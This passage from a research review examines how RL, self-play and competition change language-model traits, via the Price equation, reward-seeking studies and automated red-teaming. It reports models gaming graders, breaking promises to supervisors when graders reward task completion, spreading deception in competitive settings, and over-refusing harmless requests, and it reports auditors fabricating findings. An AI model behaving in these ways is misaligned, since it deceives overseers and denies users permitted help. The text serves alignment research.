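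Neither remedy carries over easily to open-ended work. An interpreter can't check whether a request for career advice has one right answer, or whether the advice was good. Bailey and colleagues suggest that learned checkers could take over in areas such as mathematics written in ordinary language. But a learned checker is another model, and players that train against it for long enough may find wrong answers that it accepts.

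### Has the solver acquired a new aim?

In the ungated self-consistency runs, the score stopped measuring the task, and the solver lost nearly all its skill. Two explanations fit its behavior equally well. The solver may now aim at agreement instead of truth, which would be goal drift. Or, more simply, training may have made a few fixed answers so likely that the model gives them to almost every question.

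Solvers with grounded rewards earned nothing for agreeing with one another, yet their accuracy on Python fell as far as that of solvers rewarded for agreement. This is a reason to prefer the simpler description, and it means we can't infer from low accuracy alone what a solver's behavior aims at.

These experiments also don't show that the change would last. Pu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible, but they didn't restore the gate after a collapse to see whether the model recovered. They also tested only one small model on short programming questions, so anything as general as a preference for consensus had little chance to appear.

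Such a preference would matter more in a larger model that went on to do other work. To test for it, researchers could find questions that the model answers correctly when it shows its working, then ask for the answer alone, telling the model in some cases that other copies had given a particular wrong answer. If training on self-consistency made the model more likely to agree with the copies, even when agreement wasn't rewarded, that would be much better evidence of a new aim than a fall in accuracy.

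## How training changes traits that the reward does not mention

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents of each generation only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes were tamer, but they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes to illustrate what they call trait hitchhiking, in which training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it.

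Contests could spread traits in the same way, which is one route by which they might cause goal drift.

### The Price equation for one training step

Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows a trait, such as 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. The trait's level, T, is the average score of the model's outputs. Let ω be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, so ω = 1.4 means the output has become 40% more likely.

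To get the new level, average over the old model's outputs, but weight each one by its ω:

T_new = E[ω × s_new].

Here E means the average over the old model's outputs. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. If s_new = s + Δs, then subtracting the old level, E[s], gives

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance Cov(ω, s) is E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which equals E[ωs] − E[s] because E[ω] is 1. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

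The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the outputs that become more likely tend to show the trait. The second term, called transmission, covers changes in an output's own trait score. This term is zero for traits that a reader can see in the text, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering output by 1.4 and of every other output by 0.9. The flattering share then rises to 0.2 × 1.4 = 28%, and the rest falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The selection term is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, which accounts for the whole change in flattery.

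These weights could arise without any reward for flattery. Suppose half of all outputs are right, and the step multiplies the probability of right outputs by 1.5 and of wrong ones by 0.5. If 90% of the flattering outputs are right, their average weight is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.4. If only 40% of the other outputs are right, their average weight is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. Flattery becomes more common because it is correlated with right answers, perhaps because the model learned both from the same polite textbooks.

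If the ratio of flattering outputs to others kept growing by the same factor at each step, 69% of outputs would be flattering after five steps and 95% after ten. The advantage of flattering outputs would probably shrink as the others also became more accurate.

Transmission matters when researchers measure a trait inside the network. Suppose they measure flattery by a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies it, and the training step slightly changes how the network represents flattery. If the same sentences now score 0.05 lower in the weighted average, the measured level rises by only 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, which understates how much flattery has spread.

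### Tests on a toy policy and two small models

The Price equation follows from its definitions, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still show whether a sample of outputs gives an accurate estimate of the selection term, and which traits training changes.

Soubki and colleagues began with a toy policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also carried a trait that had no effect on the reward. Although the reward function was the same in every case, over 2,000 GRPO updates the trait spread if it was more common among high-quality actions and declined if it was more common among low-quality ones.

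They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included a guess from the user, such as "My guess is B", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answers followed the hint. A score of 0 means that the hint made no difference, and 1 means that the model always copied it. They trained three runs for each level of hint accuracy:

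| Training hints that were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

In every condition, the sum of the selection terms over the 100 updates, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change.

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information. If hints are right at least half the time, a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets more reward by copying them than by guessing. Copying then helps to produce right answers, which makes it a less pure case of hitchhiking than the foxes' ears. It is still a poor strategy, because the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, which would have earned more reward than copying under any of these conditions.

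GRPO may explain why some models got stuck copying hints. Once a model copies every hint, its eight answers to a question all earn the same reward, so training provides no signal to learn arithmetic instead.

The third test used a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, trained for 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, and tracked 15 of them: five that tended to accompany right answers, five that tended to accompany wrong ones, and five neutral ones. The features linked to right answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active, while the neutral ones mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept rising after that.

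The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. However, the researchers kept transmission at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured, which may be impractical in ordinary training. They also didn't work out what the features represented. The test shows that selection changed the model's internal activity, but not that it changed anything a developer would worry about.

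### Causes, forecasts and penalties

Calculating ω requires the model from after the training step, so the Price equation can describe a change only once it has happened. It also doesn't identify the cause. If flattery becomes more common, the cause might be that a judge prefers flattering answers, that flattery accompanies correct reasoning, or that an update on quite different prompts also affected these answers.

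In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, an attempt to measure the pressures behind such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) reports that the framework worked across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. If developers can identify the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, they can try to remove that pressure instead of training against the symptoms.

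Researchers have had some success at forecasting changes from another kind of training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the non-profit Ai2, publishes its training data and checkpoints. Safety-related values became stronger when the model learned to imitate example answers and weaker when it then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. For the second stage, the researchers could predict the changes from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and real changes. According to Ai2, the company Goodfire has also used Olmo's data to trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples. Using data in these ways would be harder in self-play, because the training data don't exist until the players produce them.

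Soubki and colleagues suggest penalizing a bad trait directly:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This requires developers to know which trait to penalize and to have a reliable way of scoring it.

Preventing a trait from drifting may make the model worse at its task. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) examines one trait that rewards usually ignore, whether a model's written reasoning is in normal, readable language. Koller proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) permits unlimited drift away from normal language, while training on example answers does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned kinds of reasoning that the original model couldn't produce. Koller also proves that limiting this drift limits the expected reward. A developer may therefore have to give up some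 performance to keep a model's reasoning readable, and competition between players or companies would make that harder.

### How opponents change which traits spread

With a fixed task, the same outputs keep earning high rewards. In a contest, which outputs win depends partly on the opponent, so the covariance between a trait and reward can change sign as the opponent learns.

Suppose a poker program bluffs in 20% of hands, and its opponent folds too easily. Bluffs win, so training multiplies their probability by 1.4 and that of other plays by 0.9, which raises the bluffing rate to 28%. The opponent then learns to call bluffs. Bluffs now lose, so training multiplies their probability by 0.7, which lowers the rate to 19.6%. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training had no effect on bluffing, although it had raised the rate and then lowered it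 by about the same amount.

Other traits might help against every opponent the program meets. Hiding information is an example, since knowing less rarely helps an opponent. Selection would then keep favoring these traits, and the changes would add up. So lasting drift should occur mainly in traits that opponents don't learn to punish, and the rest should rise and fall.

This is an inference from the Price equation. The experiments on hints and internal features don't test it because they had no opponents. Developers who keep an archive of checkpoints could test it with little compute by playing one checkpoint against opponents from different stages of training and checking whether the covariance between the trait and the reward changes with the opponent.

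El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide evidence about competition, though not about opponents that fight back. They trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users:

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
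| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Nobody rewarded deception directly, so training seems to have selected for it because it helped the models win approval.

Other language models played the audience in the study, and people might have reacted differently. These audiences also didn't learn to distrust messages that had misled them, so the study resembles the first phase of the poker example, before the opponent learns to call. The 188.6% is a relative increase, which can be large when the behavior was initially rare. A model trained to sell without any rivals might become just as deceptive, so the results don't show how much competition added to the ordinary pressure to please an audience.

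### From common traits to goals

A model that deceives in 30% of its sales pitches might have learned some misleading phrases that sell well, or it might have the goal of selling and deceive whenever that helps. The percentage is the same in both cases, but only a model with that goal would invent a new lie for a new customer, or stop lying if honesty sold better.

In one well-known experiment, a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. It had behaved perfectly in training because running right and seeking the coin led to the same place, so a researcher could easily have mistaken one aim for the other.

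Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem on a larger scale. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and point to salient features as a driver of how the agents behaved there. Self-play is also a sequence of tasks, because each new opponent changes what a player has to do. A player's goals might therefore depend on which opponents it met.

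The behavioral selection model applies the idea of selection to an AI's aims. It treats the AI's behavior as the product of many internal patterns. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to reinforce that pattern. A pattern counts as a motivation if it makes the AI favor actions the AI expects to lead to some result, even if the AI has no overall plan.

Consider a coding model that earns a reward for passing tests. At least three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward:

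- The model might seek reward itself, or something very close to it.
- It might want something else in the long run, such as power, and earn rewards so that training leaves this aim in place.
- It might have a collection of narrower motivations, such as passing visible tests in one setting and pleasing a judge in another.

All three could behave identically in training and very differently after release. The motivation the designer intended may earn slightly less reward. Suppose 5% of tasks have a faulty test that only an incorrect program passes. A model that always writes the program the user wanted then earns at most 95% of the possible reward. If each training step changed the influence of motivations in proportion to their reward, the influence of a reward-seeking motivation would grow by about 5% per step relative to the intended one, or about 170-fold over 100 steps.

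In real training, models begin with tendencies learned from human text, and training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. Simple motivations may be easier to learn than elaborate ones, and quick habits may have an advantage over long chains of reasoning. These factors could matter more than a 5% difference in reward.

*Physics of RL*, a post that analyzes a mathematical toy model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. Suppose ten environments each have their own useful trick, and each successful step doubles the influence of whatever pattern produced it. After 20 steps spread evenly across the environments, each trick's influence has doubled twice, growing fourfold. The influence of a reward-seeking pattern that worked in all ten would have doubled 20 times, growing about a millionfold. Reward-seeking could therefore overtake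 the tricks even if it started thousands of times weaker.

This example holds only if reinforcing the pattern in one environment strengthens it in all the others, which may not be true. The argument also applies to motivations other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is only one of a family of simple motivations that training would favor about equally.

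### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can tell a reward-seeking model from one that wants what its developers want only in cases where the two would act differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) create such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both models that value reward for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim.

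Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only the preferences and didn't show any AI system acting on them. After this training, both copies wrote code.

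The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. (For their main comparison across coding tests, the researchers converted rates to log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

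Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants works less well, because a capable model may recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. Describing only the grader's preference in the documents also failed, because the model might use comprehensions after inferring that users wanted them too. Having the documents say that the grader and the users want different things rules out this explanation.

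To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. Training the same model to cheat on tests raised its average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a much smaller change for another model, Kimi K2.5, which seems to have learned cheating less thoroughly.

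They then tested saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. This is some evidence that later checkpoints hadn't simply learned the documents better, since that should have strengthened those other preferences too.

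A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The model broke its promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
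|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The model was able to keep its promise, because it broke it only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

This is much closer to evidence of goal drift than a fall in accuracy or a rise in flattery. The model's behavior followed its beliefs about the grader, even when these conflicted with what its developers wanted, and did so more strongly later in training. But the results come from a single training run and mostly from coding tasks, and the trend varied from test to test. The run also included no safety training, so the released o3 might not have behaved the same way. Because the run used reinforcement learning to improve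 capabilities in general, the results don't show that self-play or competition makes the problem worse.

Højmark and colleagues also explain why a penalty might not work. If developers punish a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader punishes broken promises. It would then keep its promises in similar tests and break them again where it believed nobody was checking.

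### No such effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, the blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and reported that the effect did not appear. The post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compares checkpoints from before and after the model's RLVR stage. vigji did the work during a course on AI safety research and published the code, documents and all the outputs, so other researchers can look for mistakes.

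The Olmo result weakens the claim that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seeking. But it doesn't show that the o3 results were wrong, because the two models differ in many ways. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. This would fit the argument that varied tasks favor reward-seeking, but nobody has tested the explanation. Repeating the measurement on several open models trained with different amounts and varieties of reinforcement learning would help settle this.

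Olmo did change in a related way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often the model remarks that it may be taking a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Such remarks became much more common when the model learned from example answers, nearly vanished when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and increased again during RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled them in a 32-billion-parameter version. These changes show that one training stage can reverse another's effect on a trait. They don't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice tests without caring about its score.

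### Training that spreads beneficial traits

Selection can also make good traits more common. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering. The reward favored 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

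The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and related behavior, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

The traits also spread beyond the subjects used in training. In another version of the experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The reward seems to have been essential. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the researchers kept the mixed-subject conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

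The improvements also held up under some pressure. A prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. The latter model also held up better after further training on harmful medical advice, but in that test the researchers compared it with a model from before reinforcement learning, and any long reinforcement learning run might have made its behavior harder to change.

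A reward-seeking model could also produce some of these results. It might learn what graders of good behavior look for and then recognize similar graders in the tests. The decline in cheating is some evidence against this, because cheating was the way to pass the coding tests. But a model that recognized the task as a test of honesty would also have avoided cheating. Giving the model contrasting beliefs about its grader would show more clearly whether it had become more honest or only better at spotting tests of honesty.

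In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved behavior in new subject areas and on alignment tests, and made the model more resistant to harmful role-play prompts. The results on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

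Neither study used self-play, but both suggest a possible way to limit drift in it. A reward based on fixed criteria for honesty would favor the same behavior against every opponent. If strong enough, it could offset the selection for deception in phases when deception wins. The 5% share worked alongside ordinary training tasks, but a contest that strongly rewarded deception might require a much larger share.

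## Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming rewards one model for getting past another's defenses. The attacker starts from a topic and writes a request meant to draw out a harmful answer. The defender responds, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the response was harmful. Reinforcement learning then updates the attacker, the defender or both. The judge normally stays the same across rounds, but the attacker and defender may still learn to exploit its mistakes.

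The failures of coevolution suggest at least four ways for this to go wrong:

- The attacker keeps repeating one kind of attack because it works on the current defender.
- The defender forgets how to resist attacks that the attacker has given up.
- The defender refuses every request, a mediocre stable state that is safe but useless.
- The attacker learns to produce whatever the judge counts as a success, without finding a real fault.

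### How Self-RedTeam scores its players

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system that later papers use as a baseline. One language model plays both attacker and defender, under different instructions. The attacker rewrites plain requests, half of them harmful, and tries to disguise the harmful ones and make the rest look suspicious. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other, so the defender sees only the rewritten request.

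The judge, a model called WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused. Suppose each part of the reward is worth one point. The defender gains a point for a harmless response and loses one for a harmful response. It gains another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. The defender's totals are:

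| Request | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | +2 | 0 |

Blanket refusal is not an equilibrium of this game. If the defender refused everything, the attacker would lose 2 points on each harmful request and nothing on each harmless one, so it would do best to send harmless requests. The defender would then gain by answering them.

That assumes the defender can tell which requests are harmless. If it can't, and a share q of the requests is harmful, it earns an average of 2q by refusing and −2q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 4q by answering. Refusing pays better whenever q is above one third. About half of the requests in training are harmful, so a defender that can't tell them apart should refuse them all. (Changing the sizes of the two rewards moves this threshold, but it always stays below one half.)

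Self-RedTeam also rewards the attacker when its rewrites keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, which keeps the mix of the two balanced. Half of the requests reach the defender without being rewritten.

### Self-play compared with training the defender alone

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of the Llama model with its safety training removed. They compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of requests. Both versions in the table also trained on ordinary conversations. "Attack success" is the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and "compliance" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. Both measures come from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

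| Model | Attack success: untrained | Defender only | Self-play | Compliance: untrained | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

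Self-play made all five models harder to attack than training the defender alone did, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. The pattern held in all five when the researchers left out the ordinary conversations. For the Qwen models, the extra refusals are few compared with the gain in safety. Refusing an extra 2% of requests at random would lower the attack success rate by only about 2% of its value, whereas the 14B model's rate fell by about a quarter. The increase in refusals was much larger for the Llama model without prior safety training, which refused about one harmless request in five.

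Over-refusal was worst when the Llama models couldn't reason before answering. Without hidden reasoning or ordinary conversations in training, the standard Llama model answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests. Attacks on it succeeded 2.4% of the time, the lowest rate for any version of this model, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have picked it. Adding hidden reasoning raised compliance to 85.2% and attack success to 14.0%. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model that can reason about a request should be better at recognizing a harmless one. The Qwen models lost much less compliance without reasoning, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

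Developers also need more than one test of compliance. The same Llama model that refused nearly half of WildJailbreak's harmless requests answered 98.5% of those in another benchmark, XSTest. The researchers also tested a Llama model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of having an attacker write requests. That model answered 82.4% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak but only 0.4% of those in XSTest, so a model can come close to blanket refusal on one benchmark without coevolution.

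Self-play could also erode skills that the game doesn't test. The largest Qwen model scored 36.9% on a benchmark of conversational quality before training, and 21.0% after self-play without the ordinary conversations. The reasoning format is a more likely cause of this drop than focusing brought on by the contest, because the model scored 37.7% after self-play without hidden reasoning, and only 22.5% when just the defender trained. Adding the ordinary conversations brought the score back up to 38.1%.

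### Blanket refusal as an equilibrium

Self-RedTeam also comes with a proof that, in an idealized version of the game, the defender responds safely to every possible request at a Nash equilibrium. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal, and at least 0 for any other safe response. If some request led to an unsafe response, the attacker could send only that request, and the defender would score −1 every time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so its original strategy can't have been its best.

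La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that refusing everything can be an equilibrium strategy under these assumptions. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no safe response scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything can't improve its score, and the attacker can't lower it. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious requests and answers all others helpfully, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the scores don't show which defender is useful.

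This is a sound objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee of a good model, although the theorem guarantees only safety. It applies less well to the training, where the model keeps receiving harmless requests and loses points for refusing them. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, Self-RedTeam lowered compliance on XSTest by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, and its models answered at least 99.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests.

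There are other ways to rule out blanket refusal in theory. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every request, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing everything fails this test if helpful answers to harmless requests score higher than refusals. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) keeps each player close to a reference model, which leaves its idealized game with one equilibrium, though whether that equilibrium is any good still depends on the reward.

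*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also trains one model in both roles, argues that a zero-sum reward prevents degenerate solutions in which both players improve their scores together. The reward does rule out this kind of collusion, but it leaves another degenerate solution open. The paper's judge gives the best defense score to a refusal or a safe redirection, so on this reward alone, a defender could get the best score by refusing everything.

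### One set of weights for both roles

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that the attacker and defender in self-play shouldn't share a single set of weights. Training makes successful attacks more likely and failed ones less likely, while also adjusting the same weights to remove the weaknesses that the successful attacks exploited. According to the paper, these updates conflict, and the model settles into self-consistency, where its attacks no longer challenge its defenses much.

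Part of this argument would apply to any attacker, since reinforcement learning always makes failed attacks less likely. What is special about shared weights is that the defender's update also changes the attacker. For a small update, the effect on the attacker's expected reward is approximately

η × (g_A · g_D),

where η is the step size, g_A is the direction in which the weights would have to move to improve the attacker, and g_D is the same for the defender. If the two directions are opposed, the product is negative and the defender's learning weakens the attacker. If they are unrelated, it is zero. The formula alone doesn't show which of these happens in practice.

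*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the angle between the two update directions in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over 500 episodes, the average cosine was −0.008, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The conflict is statistically clear but tiny. If both updates were the same size, the defender's would undo less than 1% of the attacker's gain from its own. However, updates based on single episodes are noisy, which pulls the cosine toward zero, so the conflict between averaged updates could be larger.

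As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the model and training two small sets of additional weights, called adapters, one for each role. This produced stronger attackers. Against the original 7B model, the adapter's attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 9% for Self-RedTeam's. At 3B, the figures were 35% and 18%. When each attacker faced the other method's defender, the adapter attackers succeeded 17–18% of the time and Self-RedTeam's 6%. Each figure comes from 100 harmful requests.

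Part of the gap at 3B arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of writing an attack. The 7B result is better evidence for the adapters, but Self-RedTeam also updates the whole model, so weight sharing between the roles isn't the only difference between the two methods. Training both roles in a single adapter would be a fairer comparison.

The evidence that separate adapters improve the defender is weaker. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak, where lower is better:

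| Model | Self-RedTeam, as its developers report | Self-RedTeam, as La Malfa and colleagues report | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 53.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 37.2% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Even in La Malfa and colleagues' own results, the adapters beat Self-RedTeam on this test only at the smallest size. The two papers' scores for Self-RedTeam also differ by 24 to 35 percentage points. The untrained models did only 3 to 10 points worse in the later paper, so harsher testing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

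The paper's claim that adapters better preserve compliance is also shaky. The paper reports an XSTest score of 91.5% for the 7B adapter model in one place but 88.4% in its main results, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 88.8%. Adapters don't guarantee stable training either. In one 7B run with larger adapters, compliance fell from 90.4% at step 50 to 3.2% at step 100. Models that collapsed this way typically printed rows of exclamation marks.

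### Attackers that repeat themselves

Attackers that train against a fixed defender tend to repeat themselves. When Self-RedTeam trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing at OpenAI when they trained only the attacker.

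But a changing defender may not be enough to keep attacks varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen attacker and a separate, smaller defender in three runs of 12 rounds. The attacker wrote several attacks for each of 26 harmful topics. Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

retained diversity = average distance between attacks on the same topic after training ÷ average distance before training.

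A value of 1 means that training hasn't changed the variety. By the end, the value was 0.61 to 0.63, a loss of 37–39%. Over the same period, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt at a topic rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, measured against the original defender. Attacks framed as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late.

Variety increased at first in two of the runs, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates. A developer who checked only then would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss of variety to about 28–32%, though it could be below 25%.

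Tava's result doesn't necessarily contradict Self-RedTeam's. Self-RedTeam compared self-play with training against a fixed defender, and looked at attacks on many topics. Tava compared trained attackers with untrained ones, and looked at repeated attacks on the same topic. A changing defender may slow the narrowing without stopping it. Tava had no run with a fixed defender, so it can't show whether the changing one helped.

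Training against several defenders seems more promising. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, and an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others. The attacker had apparently learned to search for each defender's particular weaknesses. A set of defenders like this resembles an archive of past opponents, except that the defenders' variety matters more than their age.

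*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) selects the defender from the point in training where the attacker's reward levels off, because further training might overfit the defender to a narrow range of attacks. The paper says that neither player improves after this point. But the reward can also stay level when both players improve at the same rate, which is known as the Red Queen effect. To tell the difference, developers would need to test the defender against attacks from outside the training.

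None of this looks like disengagement. In Tava's runs, the share of attack groups that gave the attacker a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%, because an attacker that had almost always failed began to succeed some of the time. Disengagement would become a danger later, if the attacker started to succeed every time.

### Auditors that invent alarming findings

An attacker can also earn rewards without finding a real fault. When Self-RedTeam trained only the attacker, only about 60% of the attacker's rewrites preserved the harmful or harmless character of the original request. In Tava's runs, nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand, and the judge may have been more likely to count a response as harmful when the request was hypothetical, which would have rewarded that style of attack.

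Wallace and colleagues built several safeguards against such exploits. The attacker gets no reward for invalid attacks. The system also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to reword it, and it rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. In many of their tasks, the defender has to finish its original job as well as resist the attack, so it can't win by refusing to work.

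The defender could also exploit the judge, but Self-RedTeam's developers found that the defender's gains held up with different judges. When a separate judge scored the results, an automated method that repeatedly revises its attacks succeeded against the 7B model 18.5% of the time, down from 30.5% before training. Training helped less against a more elaborate method that spreads an attack over several messages, which still succeeded on 80% of 50 harmful topics, compared with 88% before.

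The clearest case of judge-pleasing comes from alignment auditing, in which one model questions another to find hidden misbehavior. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to do this. They first tried two absolute scores. One measured how concerning the auditor's findings about production models were. The other was a pass or fail on whether the auditor uncovered a behavior the researchers had planted in the target's instructions.

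The auditors learned to exploit both the concern score and the pass-or-fail grade: they manufactured alarming findings or reported conclusions they hadn't established. Those trained on the concern score pressured their targets into confessions or failed outright, while those trained on the pass-or-fail grade became aggressive and manipulative.

The method worked better when the judge saw two audits of the same target in the same scenario and chose the better one. This probably helps because an alarming report has little advantage over an equally alarming one, so the judge can favor the one with better evidence. But the judge might still reward the more convincing of two fabrications, so Rosu and Wang also included harmless targets, with no planted behavior. If half the targets are harmless, an auditor that always reports a fault is wrong half the time.

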